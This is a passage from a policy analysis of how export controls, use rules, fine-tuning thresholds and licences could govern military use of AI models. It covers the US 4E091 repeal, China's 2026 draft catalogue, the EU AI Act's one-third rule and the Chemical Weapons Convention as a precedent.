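The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but exporters had until 15 May to comply. According to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025), the new administration announced two days before the deadline that it would rescind and replace the rule. Mondaq also reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement staff not to apply the rule in the meantime.

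That announcement didn't remove anything from the regulations, though people often date the repeal to it. 4E091 stayed there until 19 November 2026, when the new BIS rule on rented chips also removed 4E091 and most of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS kept the worldwide reach of its foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. The Vanguard USA quotes the agency as saying that the old rule "has never been enforced".

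In a 2025 press release, summarised in Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS objected that the rule burdened companies unnecessarily, caused friction with partners relegated to "second-tier" status, and "stifled American innovation". Kessler promised to share American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries. Mondaq reports that several prominent US technology companies thought the rule held back American business without dealing with the security problem, while other AI companies supported it.

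These complaints fit the chip controls much better than 4E091, the control on weights. For most countries that were neither on the favoured list nor under an arms embargo, BIS capped chip exports for 2025 to 2027 at 790 million units of total processing performance per country. The 2026 rule on rented chips uses the same measure. TechCrunch estimated that 12 million units equal about 750 H100s, which would put the cap at about 50,000 H100s per country. Governments and chip sellers had obvious reasons to dislike the cap. The weights control affected a few models at most, and none of the stated reasons is an argument against controlling weights in particular.

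The repeal therefore provides little evidence about whether such a control can work. No exporter ever had to comply with 4E091, so nobody knows what compliance would have cost or which transfers the control would have stopped.

### China's draft

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology issued Announcement 48, which proposes 40 additions to the country's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. According to the Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), 23 of the additions concern AI. Six of these would be bans and 17 would be licence requirements.

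ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, describes the entry closest to 4E091. An exporter would need a licence for the core technology of a large model that meets any one of these tests:

- It took at least 10^26 operations to train.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It has reached a "global leading level", which means a place in the world's top ten in public evaluations.

"Core technology" is broader than 4E091, which controlled only the weights. It covers the weights, key checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), source code, architecture, and methods for making training or use more efficient.

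The ranking test is vague. The evaluations can cover overall performance, specialised abilities, worldwide use, safety, training efficiency or other qualities, and the draft doesn't say whose rankings count. ChinaTalk points out that rankings often disagree. A high rank on one narrow measure might be enough to trigger the controls. A company could also become subject to the controls, or stop being subject to them, because a competitor released something new.

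Other entries depend on training data or on use. According to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, China would ban the export of models trained on its "core data" and offered as services, and would require a licence for those trained on "important data". The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that the regulator defines important data broadly, as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. The newspaper treats the data test and the 2-trillion-parameter test as parts of one condition, but the law firm treats them as separate entries. The law firm's reading seems more likely to be right because the firm went through the draft closely.

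A company could use important data without triggering the draft's entry on data if that data made up no more than 0.1% of the total and the company met other conditions, such as preventing the model from reproducing it. Khlaaf and colleagues had criticised the United States for restricting sales of sensitive data but not models trained on it. China's draft would close a similar gap, although its purpose is to protect the state's secrets more than individual privacy.

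China's draft also includes bans based on use. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists high-performance AI agents for defence systems, core government systems and critical infrastructure, and certain tools that write malicious code capable of attacking them. The draft combines upstream control of large models with downstream control of particular uses, whereas 4E091 was purely upstream.

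### Services, publication and registration

The Commerce Ministry set out the main exclusions in answers to reporters, reprinted in full by the Chinese technology news site IT之家 in *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). The basic test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to outside. Letting foreign customers use a model through an API, an app or a website doesn't count as such a transfer. Installing the model on a customer's machines abroad does, except for lightweight versions that run on the user's own device. A Chinese company that installs a model on its own cloud servers abroad may qualify for an automatic licence.

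Both governments therefore focus on the weights and leave hosted access mostly alone, but they treat publication differently. Under the US rule, a developer could publish a model of any size without BIS's permission, and the weights were no longer controlled once published. China's draft would exclude technology that is already public but treat the first publication of a covered model as an export. The ministry says it would grant an automatic licence for such publication almost as soon as the developer applied.

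If the process really is automatic, it will hardly slow anyone down, but the ministry would still learn about each release in advance and have a procedure it could later tighten. Akin notes that officials haven't released all the details of these simplified procedures, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns companies not to treat them as exemptions already in force.

The licence requirements are still only a proposal. Comments closed on 15 November, and on 3 December Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) still described the changes as proposed. But one part of Announcement 48 has applied since the day it came out. Until the final catalogue takes effect, exporters of the listed technologies must register with the ministry before they do any of the following:

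- transfer ownership of the technology abroad;
- license it for use abroad, which includes licensing model weights;
- let a foreign entity become its owner or actual controller;
- do anything else for which the ministry specifically requires registration.

Exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October also need registration. Registration is not a licence, and exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list. ChinaTalk found no earlier case in which China introduced interim registration together with a draft catalogue, and thinks the ministry wants better data before it decides what to license. The registration form includes a question about exports without a contract, which may be aimed at open-source releases.

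In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore, but a Chinese security review led to the deal being reversed. Under the draft's rule on foreign owners, the Chinese government could require an export licence for such a sale.

The ministry says the AI entries are meant to keep dangerous tools from people who might attack infrastructure or defence systems, and to keep AI under human control. It also says that it referred to international practice. ChinaTalk puts the entry on large models among those that mainly protect intellectual property, and says that in recent years China has used the catalogue for technologies, such as rare-earth processing, that give it leverage over other countries. The entry could serve both purposes. The breadth of "core technology" supports ChinaTalk's reading, because training methods matter far more to a competing company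 than to a hacker. The automatic licences for publication are evidence against it, since a government that wanted to keep its companies' methods to itself would not let them publish so easily.

### What the thresholds catch

According to ChinaTalk, no released Chinese model had reached an estimated 10^26 training operations as of 20 October 2026. The largest were at about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the threshold. But four had more than 2 trillion parameters, so only the parameter test could apply to released Chinese models at that date: Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B.

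The gap comes from a design called mixture of experts, which uses only a small part of the model for each token. Training cost depends on the parameters in use, so the rule of thumb becomes:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The name Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B indicates 2.4 trillion total parameters and 95 billion active ones. A model with those parameter counts would need about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10^26 operations. A dense model with 2 trillion parameters, which uses all of them for every token, would need about 8 trillion. The two tests therefore give similar results for very large dense models but different results for mixtures of experts. Chinese developers have less computing power than American ones and often choose mixtures of experts to save computation.

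Three invented closed models show the difference. The US column assumes that no published model is good enough to raise the threshold above 10^26.

| Closed model | Training tokens | FLOP | US rule | China's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 500 billion parameters | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Licence | Licence, because of computing |
| Mixture of experts, 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion active | 35 trillion | 2 × 10^25 | No licence | Licence, because of size |
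| Dense, 70 billion parameters | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | No licence | Licence only if it ranks in a top ten or another entry applies |

A parameter count is easy to check from the size of the model file. At two bytes each, 2 trillion parameters take up 4 terabytes. The amount of computation used in training can't be determined from the file. But a parameter threshold is easier to evade, because developers choose the number of parameters, and ChinaTalk expects that some could stay just below 2 trillion. A developer who cuts training computation to stay under a computation threshold will usually end up with a worse model.

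A fixed threshold also covers more models as new ones get larger. The largest models from DeepSeek, Xiaomi and several other Chinese companies have roughly 1 to 2 trillion parameters, and ChinaTalk expects their next releases to exceed the 2 trillion threshold. The Straits Times reports that Alibaba plans models with 5 to 10 trillion. Since the draft excludes anything already public, companies have a reason to publish large models before the rule is final.

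Neither numerical test would cover the 70-billion-parameter model that the armed force wanted for aerial imagery. Only China's ranking test might cover it, if the model ranked in the top ten for a specialised ability such as reading satellite pictures. Even then, the armed force could download the model freely if its developer had already published it.

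## The case for policing use: the same model serves both purposes

The US control on weights would have been stricter with a hospital in Warsaw than with an army that downloaded a published model. Critics of upstream control expect any rule about models to produce results like this. They argue that harm depends on how someone uses a model and that most uses of a general capability are useful, so a rule on the model burdens every user to reach the few who misuse it. They would regulate the use instead.

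### Why a model can't judge its own use

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make the first point with phishing emails in *AI safety is not a model property*. Such an email may only tell someone that a deadline is near and ask them to open an attachment. The malicious part is the attachment, which the model has no access to. To keep its model from writing phishing emails, a developer would therefore have to keep it from writing emails at all.

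They see the same pattern in biology. Someone trying to make a pathogen has to get materials, grow cells without killing them or getting infected, and spread the result. Most of the questions that person would ask a model are about ordinary synthetic biology, so a model that could never help that person would have to refuse all bioengineering questions.

The image sorter from the running example fits this argument even better, because it processes images of roofs and rubble, and the targeting cell can keep its maps, gun positions and orders in other software.

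Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They first included intimate images made without the subject's consent, then withdrew the example because a model can't detect whether the subject consented. Many developers block all nudity anyway, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this tradeoff is worthwhile because it restricts legitimate users much less than blocking all emails would.

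A practical test for a blanket refusal is how many legitimate users it would hurt. If a developer trained a model not to label tanks or missile launchers, the main losers would be journalists and arms-control researchers. The restriction might be worth adding on a hosted service, but an armed force that downloaded the weights could remove it by fine-tuning.

A reply titled *AI safety is sometimes a model property* argues that some safeguards belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that ruling out either is unhelpful. This seems right, and the exceptions already allow for part of it. Some of the 2024 essay's risk estimates also need fresh evidence. It rated the added risk from open models that find software vulnerabilities as low, for example, but models were much weaker then than they are now.

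Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, give another reason to doubt rules about base models. An AI system's abilities also depend on the software around the model and on how much computing power it uses while answering. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, did better on many tasks when given more time. The much smaller o1-mini beat many leading models at coding, though it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. However, Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large AI developers as organisations rather than regulate use. The rules could apply, for instance, to developers that spend more than a certain amount a year on research.

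### Who bears the burden

In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, the venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI companies, compares AI to a hammer. The law punishes a person who hurts someone with a hammer, a16z argues, but has no special rules for making hammers. Stoica (2026), in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, similarly compares AI to people. He argues that everyone is capable of crime, and states respond by punishing criminal acts and assigning liability for harm. He wants independent assessors to continuously monitor how AI systems behave in use, with testing before release only as a baseline.

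Stoica co-founded several technology companies, including Databricks, so he and a16z both have a commercial interest in light rules for developers. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but the comparison with people is weaker than it looks, because states require people to qualify before they drive or practice medicine, both of which Stoica mentions.

To illustrate the point about burden, suppose a hosted model has a million customers, 100 of whom work on hostile targeting projects. If the developer made the model refuse to sort aerial images, the other 999,900 would lose that ability too. If the developer instead screened customers with a check that catches 99% of the hostile ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it would flag 99 hostile customers and 9,999 innocent ones.

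Narayanan and Kapoor think investigators can do much better by looking at a whole account, which may contain hundreds of requests, instead of judging each request alone. If a second check had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 98 hostile customers and 100 innocent ones would still be flagged. Real checks are unlikely to be fully independent, because a customer who looks suspicious once will often look suspicious again.

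Supporters of rules on models reply that rules on use can cost more in total because they fall on every business that uses AI. The cost of compliance may also put some businesses off using AI at all. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the EU's AI Act and several US state bills show this. They count five to ten US firms at the frontier, and a rule on those firms creates no paperwork for anyone else.

Both sides have a point because they are considering different burdens. A rule on models requires paperwork from a few companies, while a broad rule on civilian uses requires it from thousands. But if the rule on models stops companies from publishing weights, everyone who would have downloaded them loses access. A rule that covers only sales to certain foreign armed forces does not burden most users, though exporters still have to check who their customers are.

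### Harm that a penalty can't undo

Punishing misuse afterwards doesn't bring back a copied file or reverse an air strike, and it may not be possible when the user is a military. Stoica's principle is that conduct illegal for a person should stay illegal when AI carries it out, and that regulation should go no further. But a soldier who kills an enemy combatant in war usually commits no crime, so a hostile army could use the image sorter for lawful strikes without breaking such a rule. When its strikes are unlawful, the developer's government will rarely be able to put the commander on trial.

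Narayanan and Kapoor would counter this sort of harm with better defences where attackers use a model's output. For phishing, these are email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which work whether a person or a model wrote the email. Their later essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes this kind of resilience the main policy for catastrophic risks. A follow-up from the Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, calls attempts to stop AI from spreading "brittle" because they rely on a single chokepoint. According to Downes's summary, the argument is also that people who aren't responsible for the harm shouldn't have their liberty limited, and the main objection to it is that resilience needs investment from many more people and organisations.

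Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, supports part of this argument. She compares the falling cost of any fixed AI capability to a world where building a nuclear bomb took less uranium every year. Upstream control of an image sorter would likewise become less effective as the sorter became cheaper to build.

Resilience helps much less against artillery, though. An email filter is cheap and can protect millions of people, whereas shelters and air defences cost far more than the image sorter and won't protect everyone. The case for policing military use therefore depends mostly on rules that apply before anyone hands over the model.

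### A treaty that bans by purpose

The strongest legal precedent for such rules is the Chemical Weapons Convention. Article II defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through its action on life processes. Toxic chemicals and their precursors (the chemicals used to make them) are chemical weapons unless they are intended for a permitted purpose and their "types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion.

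The permitted purposes are:

- industrial, agricultural, medical, research and other peaceful work;
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons;
- military uses that don't depend on a chemical's toxicity as a method of warfare;
- law enforcement, including riot control.

Chlorine shows why the drafters worded it this way. Waterworks use chlorine to disinfect drinking water, and armies used it as a weapon in the First World War. Banning it outright would have been absurd, but omitting it from a list of banned chemicals would have left a gap. The criterion also covers poisons not yet invented. A ban on a purpose doesn't go out of date the way a threshold of 10^26 operations does as training methods improve.

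The criterion would be harder to apply to AI than to chemicals. The quantity of a chemical is evidence of intent, because a waterworks has no use for far more than its customers need. A single copy of a model is enough for either purpose. The type of model could sometimes be evidence, since a derivative model trained to find tanks is hard to explain as disaster relief, but having the base model would not indicate which use someone intended.

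The treaty's parties had also agreed that nobody should use chemical weapons. States have no such agreement about using AI in targeting, which many armed forces regard as legitimate. They would first have to define a prohibited purpose, such as letting a system choose people to kill without human approval.

The treaty also lists particular chemicals in three schedules, so that inspectors know what to check, rather than relying on purpose alone. India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention describes a fourth category for other chemical production facilities. According to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), states regularly declare what they have, and OPCW inspectors visit declared military and industrial sites. States can also request challenge inspections, and the OPCW investigates alleged use of chemical weapons.

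Some of these rules apply well before anyone fills a weapon. A plant can count as a chemical weapons production facility if its equipment makes, in the final stage of production, either a Schedule 1 chemical or another chemical that is usable in weapons and for which the country has no permitted use above one tonne a year. There are exceptions for very small plants and unavoidable by-products.

The treaty defines what is banned by purpose, but its checks largely target particular chemicals and sites. This works partly because some of the chemicals have hardly any peaceful use. If states drew up a similar list for AI, a general-purpose base model would fit poorly because nearly all of its uses are permitted. A model trained specifically to recognise weapons would fit better, but it is also much easier to hide.

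### How US end-use controls work

Part 744 of the US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) applies a similar idea to trade through end-use controls. Some of these controls already cover general-purpose goods. For example, eCFR's *Restrictions on certain exports, reexports and transfers (in-country) of microprocessors* restricts general-purpose microprocessors for military uses and users.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, last updated in December 2024, is the main military rule. A "military end use" includes building an item into a weapon and anything that supports or contributes to a weapon's operation, maintenance, development or production. Using an image sorter to help an artillery unit choose where to fire would probably qualify. A "military end user" can be an army, a national police force, a government intelligence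 agency or a company whose work supports military end uses.

A second rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*, covers intelligence and reconnaissance organisations within the armed forces. It applies to any item subject to the EAR, and licence applications face a presumption of denial.

Both rules cover only certain countries, and the military rule is much stricter for some than for others. For Russia and Belarus, it covers every item subject to the EAR. For China, Burma, Cambodia, Nicaragua and Venezuela, it covers only the items in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 744*, which identifies items by their control list numbers. The control list has had no dedicated entry for model weights since 4E091 was removed, so the supplement probably doesn't cover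 them.

The table shows how this applies to unpublished weights of the 70-billion-parameter model when the exporter knows who the recipient is. It does not cover other US rules, such as those on arms exports.

| Recipient | Licence needed under these two rules? |
|---|---|
| Russian artillery unit | Yes, and BIS has a policy of denial |
| Chinese military intelligence bureau | Yes, with a presumption of denial |
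| Chinese artillery unit with no reconnaissance role | Probably not |
| Brazilian artillery unit | No |
| Chinese hospital with no military ties | No |

The model would do the same job for all three artillery units, so these controls depend less on how the item would be used than on which country's armed forces want it. That suits a government worried about particular rivals, but it falls well short of a general rule against misuse.

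### Who would have to know, and when

A company needs a licence under these rules if it has "knowledge", at the time of export, that the item is at least partly for a restricted use or user. Section 772.1 of the EAR defines knowledge to include awareness of a high probability that this is the case. Officials can infer that awareness when a company consciously disregards or avoids the facts, so a company can't protect itself by not asking.

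A red flag is a sign that a shipment may be going to a restricted use, such as a buyer's refusal to say what the item is for. The exporter has to resolve it before going ahead. According to National Law Review, one red flag under the November 2026 data-centre rule is a data centre that can't or won't give enough information about its customers.

Suppose the developer keeps its model closed but sells a copy to a mapping contractor abroad, in a country where the military rule covers every item. If the contract mentions an artillery brigade, the developer needs a licence before it sends the file. If the contractor instead describes a relief project and nothing contradicts this, the developer can lawfully send the file under the two rules, even if the contractor is lying.

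A year later, the contractor gives the model to the army. The EAR treats a change of end use or end user within the same country as a "transfer (in-country)", which needs a licence if an export for that purpose would have needed one. But now it is the contractor who knows about the change and must apply for the licence. The US government may never hear about it. If it does, it can cut the contractor off from future American goods and perhaps prosecute someone, but it can't get the file back.

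When the developer has published the weights, there is usually no exporter to question, because the EAR doesn't generally apply to published technology. An American engineer who helped an armed force adapt the model might still be breaking the law. In a January 2021 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted Americans' support for certain foreign military intelligence services. The bureau's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed extending the restriction to other military users.

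Developers' terms rarely limit how their models are used. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Only 106 had an acceptable use policy. About 61% had permissive licences, such as Apache 2.0 or MIT, which leave little legal room to limit use.

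A provider that hosts a model can keep learning about a customer throughout the contract, but it may not be exporting anything if the model runs on a US server. The same question arises with rented computing capacity, which BIS used to treat as outside the export rules.

BIS can avoid some of these difficulties by notifying a company directly that particular exports need a licence because of an unacceptable risk of military use. BIS then no longer has to show what the company knew about the buyer. A senior BIS official must approve the notice, and if officials give it orally, they must follow it with a written version within two working days. A company that has received no notice must still follow the ordinary rule.

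These letters can be powerful, and officials decide how narrowly to apply end-use controls. A July 2026 article in National Law Review describes an April 2025 letter that required a licence for Nvidia's H20 chips going to China. Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, and the only public record of the letter was the company's securities filing. In June 2026, another letter required licences for any foreign person to use two new Anthropic models, reportedly under the military-intelligence rule. If that report is right, BIS used a power meant for particular military users to restrict base models for almost everyone abroad.

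### States exempt their own forces

Rules on use often exempt armed forces. Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company that also sells such a system for civilian use must comply with the Act for that use, but armed forces can still use the system for the excluded purposes.

Oddly, the Act can regulate a system more strictly when it is used for rescue than when it is used for war. It treats a system as high-risk if it sets priorities for sending out emergency crews. An image sorter that did this after an earthquake would probably have to meet the requirements that Stoica criticises, including those on accuracy and data. The Act would impose none of these requirements if an army used the sorter only to prioritise targets for its guns.

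Military exemptions are a serious objection to relying on use rules alone, but they aren't a reason to prefer upstream control. The US control on weights did not limit what American forces could do with American models, and chip export controls don't either. A government that restricted large models at home could also exempt its military contractors.

An international agreement based on purpose can go further and bind a state's own army, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main precedent for controlling a scarce input, let five states keep their nuclear weapons. Still, a training limit on every developer in every country would have one advantage over a use rule that exempts the military, because armed forces would have less capable models to adapt.

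## Rules that attach to fine-tuning and modification

Armed forces and their contractors usually have to modify a general model before it is much use for military work, so a government could leave the base model unregulated and put duties on whoever modifies it. Deciding which modifications matter is difficult because companies routinely fine-tune models for ordinary commercial reasons. A rule could identify them by the amount of computing used, how much the model's abilities changed, or the data used. A developer can also try to bind later users through the licence on its model's weights.

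### The EU's one-third threshold

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, roughly whoever develops it and puts it on the EU market, but doesn't specify when someone who modifies a model becomes a provider too. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator for this is whether the modification took more than one third of the computing used to train the original model.

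The 70-billion-parameter model took 6.3 × 10^24 operations to train, so the threshold is a third of that, 2.1 × 10^24. The military fine-tune took 4.2 × 10^19 operations, which is 1/50,000 of the threshold.

Modifiers often don't know how much computing the original developer used. If they can't estimate it, the European Commission substitutes a third of 10^23 operations, or a third of 10^25 if the original model counts as posing systemic risk. The table uses the lower figure because this model took fewer than 10^25 operations, and it assumes the same rental price as before.

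| | FLOP | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|
| Military fine-tune | 4.2 × 10^19 | about $160 |
| Fallback threshold | 3.3 × 10^22 | about $130,000 |
| One third of the original training | 2.1 × 10^24 | about $8 million |

Even the fallback is about 800 times the size of the military job.

The Commission made the threshold relative so that it would apply equally to large and small models. When someone retrains the whole model, the parameter count cancels out, and the test is whether the modifier used more than a third as many tokens as the original developer, which here means 5 trillion tokens. If an image is 1,000 tokens, the armed force would need 5 billion images to reach the threshold, while its fine-tuning set would hold 100,000.

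The rule measures the amount of computing used, which is a poor guide to whether a model's purpose has changed. A company that trained the model on 6 trillion more tokens of ordinary text would become a provider, even if its customers used the result for the same jobs as before. The armed force spends $160 on computing to turn a general model into part of a targeting process, which leaves it far below the threshold. The US control on weights had the same weakness, because it also set its fine-tuning allowance in computing operations.

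The European Commission wanted the threshold to spare ordinary businesses, and its *General FAQ* describes the exclusion of most fine-tuning as an advantage. The guidelines acknowledge that few modifications reach the threshold today and describe the test as mainly forward-looking. That is reasonable for a law about a civilian market, but it makes the threshold a poor template for controlling weapons.

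Several other features would exempt the military project. An armed force outside the EU that keeps its derivative model to itself never puts it on the EU market, and the Act doesn't cover exclusively military systems anyway. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that the threshold applies only to downstream modifiers. If the original developer fine-tunes its own model, the result is legally still the same model. Fine-tuning can also make a model too narrow to count as general-purpose, as might happen with an image sorter that produces only boxes and labels.

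A project that crosses the threshold can still go ahead, but the new provider has to document its changes, adopt a copyright policy for the data it added and publish a summary of that data. If the original model posed systemic risk, the new provider must also notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks of the modified version.

The guidelines are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

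The one-third rule seems not to have changed in 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no amendment on modifiers among that summer's changes to the Act. It dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026, a year after the date on the Commission's page, but this looks more like an error than a new version. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that the Commission planned to review compute thresholds, which could include the one-third threshold.

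### Testing what changed

The same Act also attaches rules to a change of purpose, even without further training. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that an AI system can move into a stricter risk tier when someone repurposes it for a high-risk area. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* gives the example of a personnel department that starts screening job candidates with ChatGPT. On their reading, the employer immediately becomes the provider of a high-risk system.

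This works because the Act lists the high-risk uses and the original system had an intended purpose that a modification could change. A general-purpose model has no such purpose. A regulator could instead compare the model's behaviour before and after the modification, as proposed in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre.

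They prefer to score both versions on four broad cognitive abilities and add up the differences. If the total is large enough, the modified model counts as new. They accept that this would miss a modification that improved the model only at a few specific tasks, and the military fine-tune is that kind of modification.

The alternative is to give both versions the same multiple-choice questions and measure how often they agree, with a correction for chance:

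agreement score = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 1 means the models always agree, and 0 means they agree no more often than two unrelated models of the same accuracy would. Pacchiardi and colleagues would ideally use the probability each model gives to every option, but a simpler version uses only the answers the models choose.

Suppose that the original model and the military version each get 80% of a four-option general test right and choose the same answer 95% of the time. Unrelated models would agree about 65% of the time, so the similarity score is 0.86. On a test about military vehicles seen from the air, the original gets 40% right and the military version 90%, and they agree on 45% of questions. Unrelated models would agree on 38%, so the score is only 0.11. The general test therefore suggests that little has changed, even though the military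 version is in effect a different model on the vehicle test.

A capability test can therefore catch a small military fine-tune, but only if the tester thinks to include questions about military vehicles. The regulator also needs a copy of the modified model, which an armed force that trains its model in private won't supply. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave policymakers to choose the cut-off.

They also consider simpler proxies for how much a modification changes a model's abilities, such as its cost or the amount and variety of data used. These would need to be tested first, because some methods change a model far more than others for the same amount of computing. A regulator could apply one popular method to several models in varying amounts, measure how much their abilities changed, and check whether computing or data predicted the change.

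Hacker and Holweg would keep the computing threshold and add a "consequence scan", a structured assessment of the harm a modification might cause. A modifier could become a provider under either test. Their main objection is that even a very small fine-tune can change a model's behaviour sharply and unexpectedly. They were responding to the Commission's consultation draft, but the objection also applies to the final rule. They would worry little about a model connected to an ordinary company archive and much more about one connected to the files of a nuclear oversight agency, although neither connection requires training.

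The scan is a much better way to assess the image sorter than counting operations. An honest mapping contractor would have to consider what happens if an artillery unit gets the model, or if the model labels a hospital as a barracks. But the modifier carries out the scan, so a dishonest contractor could describe the work as a relief project. The scan seems more useful against carelessness than against a state that wants the weapon.

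### What a data test would need to see

A government could also regulate the data used to modify a model, as China's draft export rules already do for models trained on sensitive data. A rule aimed at weapons might require a licence to fine-tune a model on labelled images of military vehicles. This would track the purpose of the work more closely than a computing threshold, because a serious targeting project probably needs such images.

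To apply the rule, an inspector would need several things:

- the images as well as the labels, since a contractor could rename "tank" as "class 7";
- a record of where the images came from;
- evidence that the contractor used this dataset, and no other, to produce these weights.

The size of the dataset wouldn't help much, because a set of 100,000 pictures of tanks can match a set of 100,000 pictures of tractors in both size and variety. The rule also wouldn't settle ambiguous cases, such as pictures of collapsed buildings.

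Training on another model's output makes the problem worse. A contractor could use an existing military model to label newly generated pictures, then train the image sorter on them. The armed force's own photographs would never appear in the dataset. Chae and colleagues call this kind of gap "hidden heritage". They found no standard way for developers to disclose that a model was trained on another model's output, so the next user can't tell what shaped it.

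The EU already has a partial data rule, which requires model developers to publish a summary of their training content. This applies to developers of open-weight models even when they are exempt from other paperwork. Someone who modifies a model must publish a summary only after crossing the one-third threshold. Requiring a short summary from everyone who sells or publishes a derivative model would give regulators more information, but it would also create paperwork for thousands of small developers. It would reveal nothing about models that armed forces train for themselves.

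### Licences that follow the weights

A developer can set conditions in a model's licence without a regulator, and in theory they bind everyone who later receives the weights. The best-known test involves Meta's Llama models, whose licence banned military use. Researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces, reportedly still built a military chatbot, ChatBIT, on a Llama model. Özcan and colleagues cite this alleged use as evidence that what people can technically do with open weights matters more than what a licence permits.

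In November 2024, Meta exempted US defence work from its ban on military use. The ban had probably restrained American forces more than Chinese ones, because an American defence contractor has lawyers and a reputation to protect, while a Chinese military laboratory has little reason to fear a lawsuit from Meta. The exemption removed that imbalance, but it also showed that the developer decides which armed forces may use the model and can change that decision.

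ChatBIT is fairly weak evidence about the military value of open weights. A research chatbot isn't a fielded weapon, and the researchers might have done as well with another published model. It is better evidence about the limits of licences, since the ban on military use evidently didn't deter the researchers.

A developer might struggle to enforce its licence even against someone within reach of a court. Chae and colleagues note that most licences for open models rely on copyright, which generally requires a human author, and courts may well decide that weights don't have one. The developer could use contract law instead, but would have to show that the user agreed to the terms or at least had proper notice of them. US courts have been sceptical of terms that a website merely links to.

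Many developers have given up the option of restricting use through their licences. Of the 500 popular models that Chae and colleagues examined, 223 used the Apache 2.0 licence and 63 used MIT. Both are open-source software licences, and the standard definition of open source forbids licences from discriminating against any field of use, including military work. Apache 2.0 grants broad rights to use and modify the material, doesn't require users to accept anything first, and sets out in full the conditions for passing copies on. A separate ban on military use would conflict with rights the developer has already granted.

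Some developers add a usage policy anyway. Alibaba mostly releases its Qwen models, which make up 19.2% of the sample, under Apache 2.0, but it also publishes a usage policy that the models' documentation doesn't mention. Chae and colleagues propose a revised Apache licence with the usage policy attached. They would also have repositories ask users to acknowledge the rules before downloading, and remove models that people repeatedly misuse. These changes would resolve the legal contradiction between licence and policy and give developers a better case in court, but they wouldn't help developers find out what an armed force does with a downloaded model.

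Under the EU's AI Act, a licence with restrictions can still count as open-source if the restrictions address significant risks to safety, security or fundamental rights and are proportionate and non-discriminatory. A ban on all weapons work might meet these conditions, but an exception for one country's forces would make it harder to defend as non-discriminatory.

### Who is responsible in a chain of models

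Most of these rules are written for one original developer and one modifier, but modified models are often modified again. Suppose that four companies modify the 70-billion-parameter model one after another, each using 30% of the computing that the original training took. Together they add about 7.6 × 10^24 operations, more than the original training, and bring the total to about 1.4 × 10^25. No company has used more than a third of the original amount, so none of them becomes a provider.

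The Commission's draft partly addressed this. According to Hacker and Holweg, it would also have made a modifier a provider if the modification took the combined total past 10^25, the point at which the Act presumes systemic risk. This would have covered the second company if the total included earlier modifications. The final guidelines' section on modifiers doesn't include that test.

Licences become complicated in the same way. DeepSeek has released models made by training other developers' smaller models on answers from its own model. Chae and colleagues report that these come under both the MIT licence and the terms of the models they started from. Anyone who adapts one of them further has to work out which restrictions still apply, often from documentation that has lost some of the details.

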